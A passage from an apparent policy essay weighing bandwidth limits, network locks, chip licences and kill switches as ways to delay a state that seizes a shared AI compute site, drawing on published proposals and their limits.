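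Other people will do that research anyway. So far, published results fall short of the 10,000-fold cut in traffic that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step, Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers cut traffic about 100-fold, and INTELLECT-1's settings cut it about 200-fold. Even with a 10,000-fold cut, Scher and Thiergart expected their limit to slow training by a factor of 100. However, their calculation covers data parallelism in most detail and does not account for future methods, and they describe the limit as an illustration.

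The members also have little room to tighten the bandwidth limit as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kilobytes per second is close to the 85 that a pod needs to serve text, though better text compression would reduce that need. Lucid Computing's looser limit relies more on the pods being too small for the model, and that protection weakens if the members later need larger pods to serve larger models. Ansari puts limits built into chips in the lowest readiness class and cites a warning that distributed training makes their long-term value "increasingly questionable".

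### Locks and kill switches in the host's hands

A host that seized its site would have the building, the chips, the network equipment and as much time as the other states allowed. A lock in the network equipment would not last long. Scher and Thiergart say a state could very easily break an agreement based on such equipment, because it would only need to change the connections. The host would have to obtain and install ordinary switches and cables, which might take weeks or months. The 300 years would then shrink to 1,000 days plus that delay.

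A lock inside each chip would be harder to remove. In James Petrie's design, the most detailed that Ansari reviews, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls an essential circuit. A block stops its circuit unless it periodically receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

Such a licence has an advantage over a kill switch that waits for a command. A host that has seized a site can cut the cable before the command arrives, but if the chips need regular licence renewal, cutting the cable eventually disables them. Forethought does not specify how its kill switches would work, which could determine whether they are of any use.

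Licences can also run out after a set amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips with a fixed budget of FLOP, which stop or slow down severely once it is used up. A budget would limit a seized site more directly than an expiry date does, because the members could set it just high enough for the next stage of the approved job. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a simple licensing system could be added to some existing chips within a year through a firmware update, if they have certain fairly common security features.

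A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the locks on individual chips. Ansari argues that it could not afford to do so for thousands of them. A seized site has 14,500 chips, so this would favour the ten states. He worries more about a weakness inserted during design or manufacture that works on every chip in a production run. A flaw in the licensing logic could have the same effect.

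He concludes that chips need only be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later. This makes sense when a government wants to cheat in secret, but it doesn't help much against a seizure, which the other members already know about. Those members need chips that stop working when someone interferes with them. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of chips with built-in compliance checks, requires that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device. Petrie and his colleagues propose enclosures that blow tiny fuses in the chip when they detect an intrusion, but they admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

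States would also have to trust whoever builds the locks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification, and that the device locks if the two processors disagree. The blocs could also put one protective enclosure inside another. Each bloc would then have to trust only its own part. If this raised the overhead from 5% to 10% of chip costs, as in their example, the ten states would pay about $120 million more. The arrangement works best with two blocs and would be much harder for ten states that all distrust one another.

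Joint licences would make every large job subject to negotiation between states. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use a mutual veto mainly as leverage, to make a leading country slow down or share its technology. A member of the pool could use its veto the same way in an unrelated trade dispute. They also note that a state willing to break the rules openly could move its work to chips without such controls. The locks therefore delay a host only as long as the other members can keep it from getting unlocked chips.

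Timing is another difficulty. Ansari cites an estimate that controls on the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widely enough used. If chip companies started now, the pool could not count on these controls before about 2032. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeated the judgement that enforcement mechanisms are mostly policy proposals and not yet designs that engineers could build.

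Some components exist. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock with a licence, Nvidia's chips can prove which software they are running, and the group Amodo has built a prototype that limits traffic for each tray of chips. But there seems to be no published test in which engineers with full possession of a locked site tried to get its chips training together again. Until someone runs such a test, the members can't quantify the delay that locks would add, and can calculate with any confidence only the delay that comes from the number of chips at the site.
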